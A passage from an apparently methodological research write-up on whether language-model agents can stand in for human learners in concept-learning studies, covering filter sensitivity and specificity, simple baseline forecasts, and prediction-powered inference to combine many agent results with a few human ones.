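The filter's value also depends on how common good concepts are. If people could learn only 10 of the 200 concepts, the same filter would keep 65, of which 8 would be good. If people could learn 100, it would keep 110, of which 80 would be good. A filter that works well on textbook concepts may therefore work less well on features from inside a model, where good concepts could be much rarer.

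Accuracy is a bad summary of these results. The filter in the table classifies 144 of the 200 concepts (72%) correctly, but a filter that rejected every concept would classify 80% correctly without finding any learnable ones. Researchers should instead report the filter's sensitivity (the share of learnable concepts it keeps) and specificity (the share of the others it rejects).

In the replication results that Hullman and colleagues review, models often found effects that people didn't show, which illustrates why both are necessary. A filter with the highest rates in those results would keep 81% of the good concepts but also 83% of the bad ones. About 20% of the concepts it kept would be good, the same as in a random selection.

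The proposed experiment can measure these shares only roughly. If people learn eight of the 20 concepts in the bottom third, the estimated share is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 64%. Researchers should also decide before the experiment how large a gain counts as learning, so that they can't later choose the cutoff that makes the filter look best.

### Could something simpler do as well?

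Agents are useful only if they predict better than simpler forecasts. The simplest forecast gives every concept the same score, and it can be hard to beat. In a 2024 contest to predict how difficult medical exam questions are, the winning entry had a typical error of 0.299. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, note that predicting the average difficulty for every question gave an error of 0.311, which was good enough for 16th place out of 43.

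Their own method did much better. They used open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, to pick the harder question in each pair. They also had models answer the questions and recorded the models' confidence. Predictions based on these signals and basic facts about each question had a correlation of 0.447 with real difficulty on the contest's test questions and 0.494 on a second exam. The contest winner had reached 0.25. Comparing pairs worked better than rating one question at a time, and adding the models' own answers helped only slightly.

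Claude Opus 5 did about as well by just rating each question, with correlations of 0.443 and 0.488. The 201 test questions are too few to show that 0.443 is an improvement over GPT-5, whose ratings reached 0.36 on the full set that these questions come from. The interval around 0.443 runs from about 0.32 to 0.55, which includes GPT-5's result.

Simulated classes have a clearer advantage over simple text predictors. When Acquaye and colleagues predicted the difficulty of their school maths questions from word statistics alone, the best method had correlations of 0.36, −0.04 and 0.30 for grades 4, 8 and 12. Their best simulated classes reached at least 0.75 in every grade.

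For a study of concept learning, there are at least three forecasts that agents should have to beat:

- The length of the concept's description, which costs nothing to measure.
- Its logical complexity, if it can be written as a formula. The Bayesian program that Loo and colleagues used is a stronger version of this, because it also takes the examples into account.
- Ratings by people who teach the subject. A few teachers could rate 60 concepts in an afternoon.

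Beating each forecast separately isn't enough, because agents may succeed mostly by responding to the same thing. The difficulty labels that An and Wang studied were higher for longer questions, for example. Suppose that agents' gains correlate with people's at 0.6, that short descriptions correlate with people's gains at 0.5, and that agents also do better when descriptions are short, with a correlation of 0.6. The share of variation in people's gains that the two predictors explain together is

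$$\frac{0.6^2 + 0.5^2 - 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.6^2} \approx 0.39.$$

Length explains 25% by itself. Running the agents therefore adds 14 percentage points, though the agents alone would seem to explain 36%.

The comparison should also be made in a domain that wasn't used to choose the agents, prompts or predictors. Li and colleagues note that hand-picked features of a text may predict difficulty poorly in new domains, so a change of domain could hurt the simple forecasts as much as the agents. Parkinson and colleagues found that one version of their system was 44% better than another on the benchmark, but its correlation with local people's ratings was 0.250, no better than the 0.262 of the version they had already deployed. Researchers could set up the proposed experiment using the rules about shapes, freeze the setup, and then test in a new domain whether agents still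 beat description length on features from a language model.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) suggests expressing the result as an equivalent sample size, the amount of human data an ordinary algorithm would need to predict people as well as the language model does. If a simple formula fitted to human results on 15 concepts predicts the rest as well as agents do, using agents saves researchers from testing 15 concepts on people, which may or may not justify the effort of running the agents.

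### Combining many agent results with a few human ones

Agents can be useful even if nobody trusts their scores. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to get valid confidence intervals by combining a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions, without assuming anything about how good the predictions are.

Suppose that researchers have 1,060 candidate concepts and want to know how much people would gain on them on average. Agents learn all of them, and people learn 60 chosen at random. The estimate is

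$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{60} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{1000} - \bar{f}_{60}\right),$$

where $\bar{Y}_{60}$ is people's average gain on the 60 concepts, $\bar{f}_{60}$ is the agents' average gain on the same 60, and $\bar{f}_{1000}$ is the agents' average gain on the rest. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the original method.

If people gain an average of 20 points on the 60 concepts, and agents gain 33 on the same concepts and 31 on the others, the estimate is 20 + (31 − 33) = 18 points. The estimate is two points below people's average because the agents' results suggest that the 60 concepts happened to be slightly easier than the rest. The agents' 13-point overestimate of people's gain cancels out because it appears in both of the agents' averages.

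Bad predictions can still add noise to the estimate. If agents' and people's gains have the same variance, the original method is less precise than using the human results alone whenever the correlation between them is below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing $\lambda$ from the data. If the agents' gains are uncorrelated with people's, $\lambda$ will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the human average.

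With the best $\lambda$ and many more agent results than human ones, the number of human measurements needed falls by a fraction about equal to the square of the correlation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives this rule and tests it on medical data. A correlation of 0.4 reduces the human measurements needed by 16%, and one of 0.8 reduces them by 64%. The rule uses the observed correlation because noise in people's scores limits how well anything can predict them. With an observed correlation of 0.59, the 60 concepts in the example would give an estimate about as precise as 89 concepts tested on people alone.

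The savings vary widely. In one example, a good prediction of cell types from gene activity reduced the number of cells that experts had to label from 785 to 306. Predicting blood pressure from age, weight and similar facts reduced the number of patients needed from 187 to 142. For melanoma, which appeared in only 1.8% of the images, the best model reduced the number of labels only from 1,334 to 1,296.

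The filter from the 200-concept example has the same weakness when outcomes are rare. If researchers used its results to help estimate what share of concepts people can learn, they would need about 17% fewer human tests if the true share were 20%, but only about 2% fewer if it were 2%.

So far, predicting human behaviour has also reduced the need for human data only modestly. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combination was at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. In two large surveys with 100 human responses each, the improvement was at most 14%. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have enough human data to correct a model's errors might be just as satisfied with the human data alone.

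The method estimates averages, so it can't show whether people could learn any particular concept. The concepts tested on people must be a random sample of the candidates, or researchers must know each concept's chance of selection and adjust for it. The usual formulas become unreliable when fewer than about 20 to 25 concepts are tested on people. Testing agents on more than 10 to 20 times as many concepts as are tested on people adds little precision.

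The method may be more useful for comparing two explanations. If people learn some concepts from a rule and others from examples, researchers can estimate the average difference between the two, using agents' results to make the estimate more precise. The improvement in precision depends on whether the difference in agents' gains predicts the difference in people's. Agents could be good at predicting which concepts are hard and still be useless for this comparison, for much the same reason that an agent with small errors can rank two similar explanations in the wrong order.

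Researchers can also choose how to divide human participants among concepts. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) assigns more respondents to the survey questions on which a model's predictions leave the most uncertainty, and uses earlier surveys to predict which questions those will be. In a proxy study, researchers would recruit more people for the kinds of concept that agents have forecast badly. The first few experiments would have to cover all kinds of concept equally, since nobody yet has records of how well agents forecast each kind.
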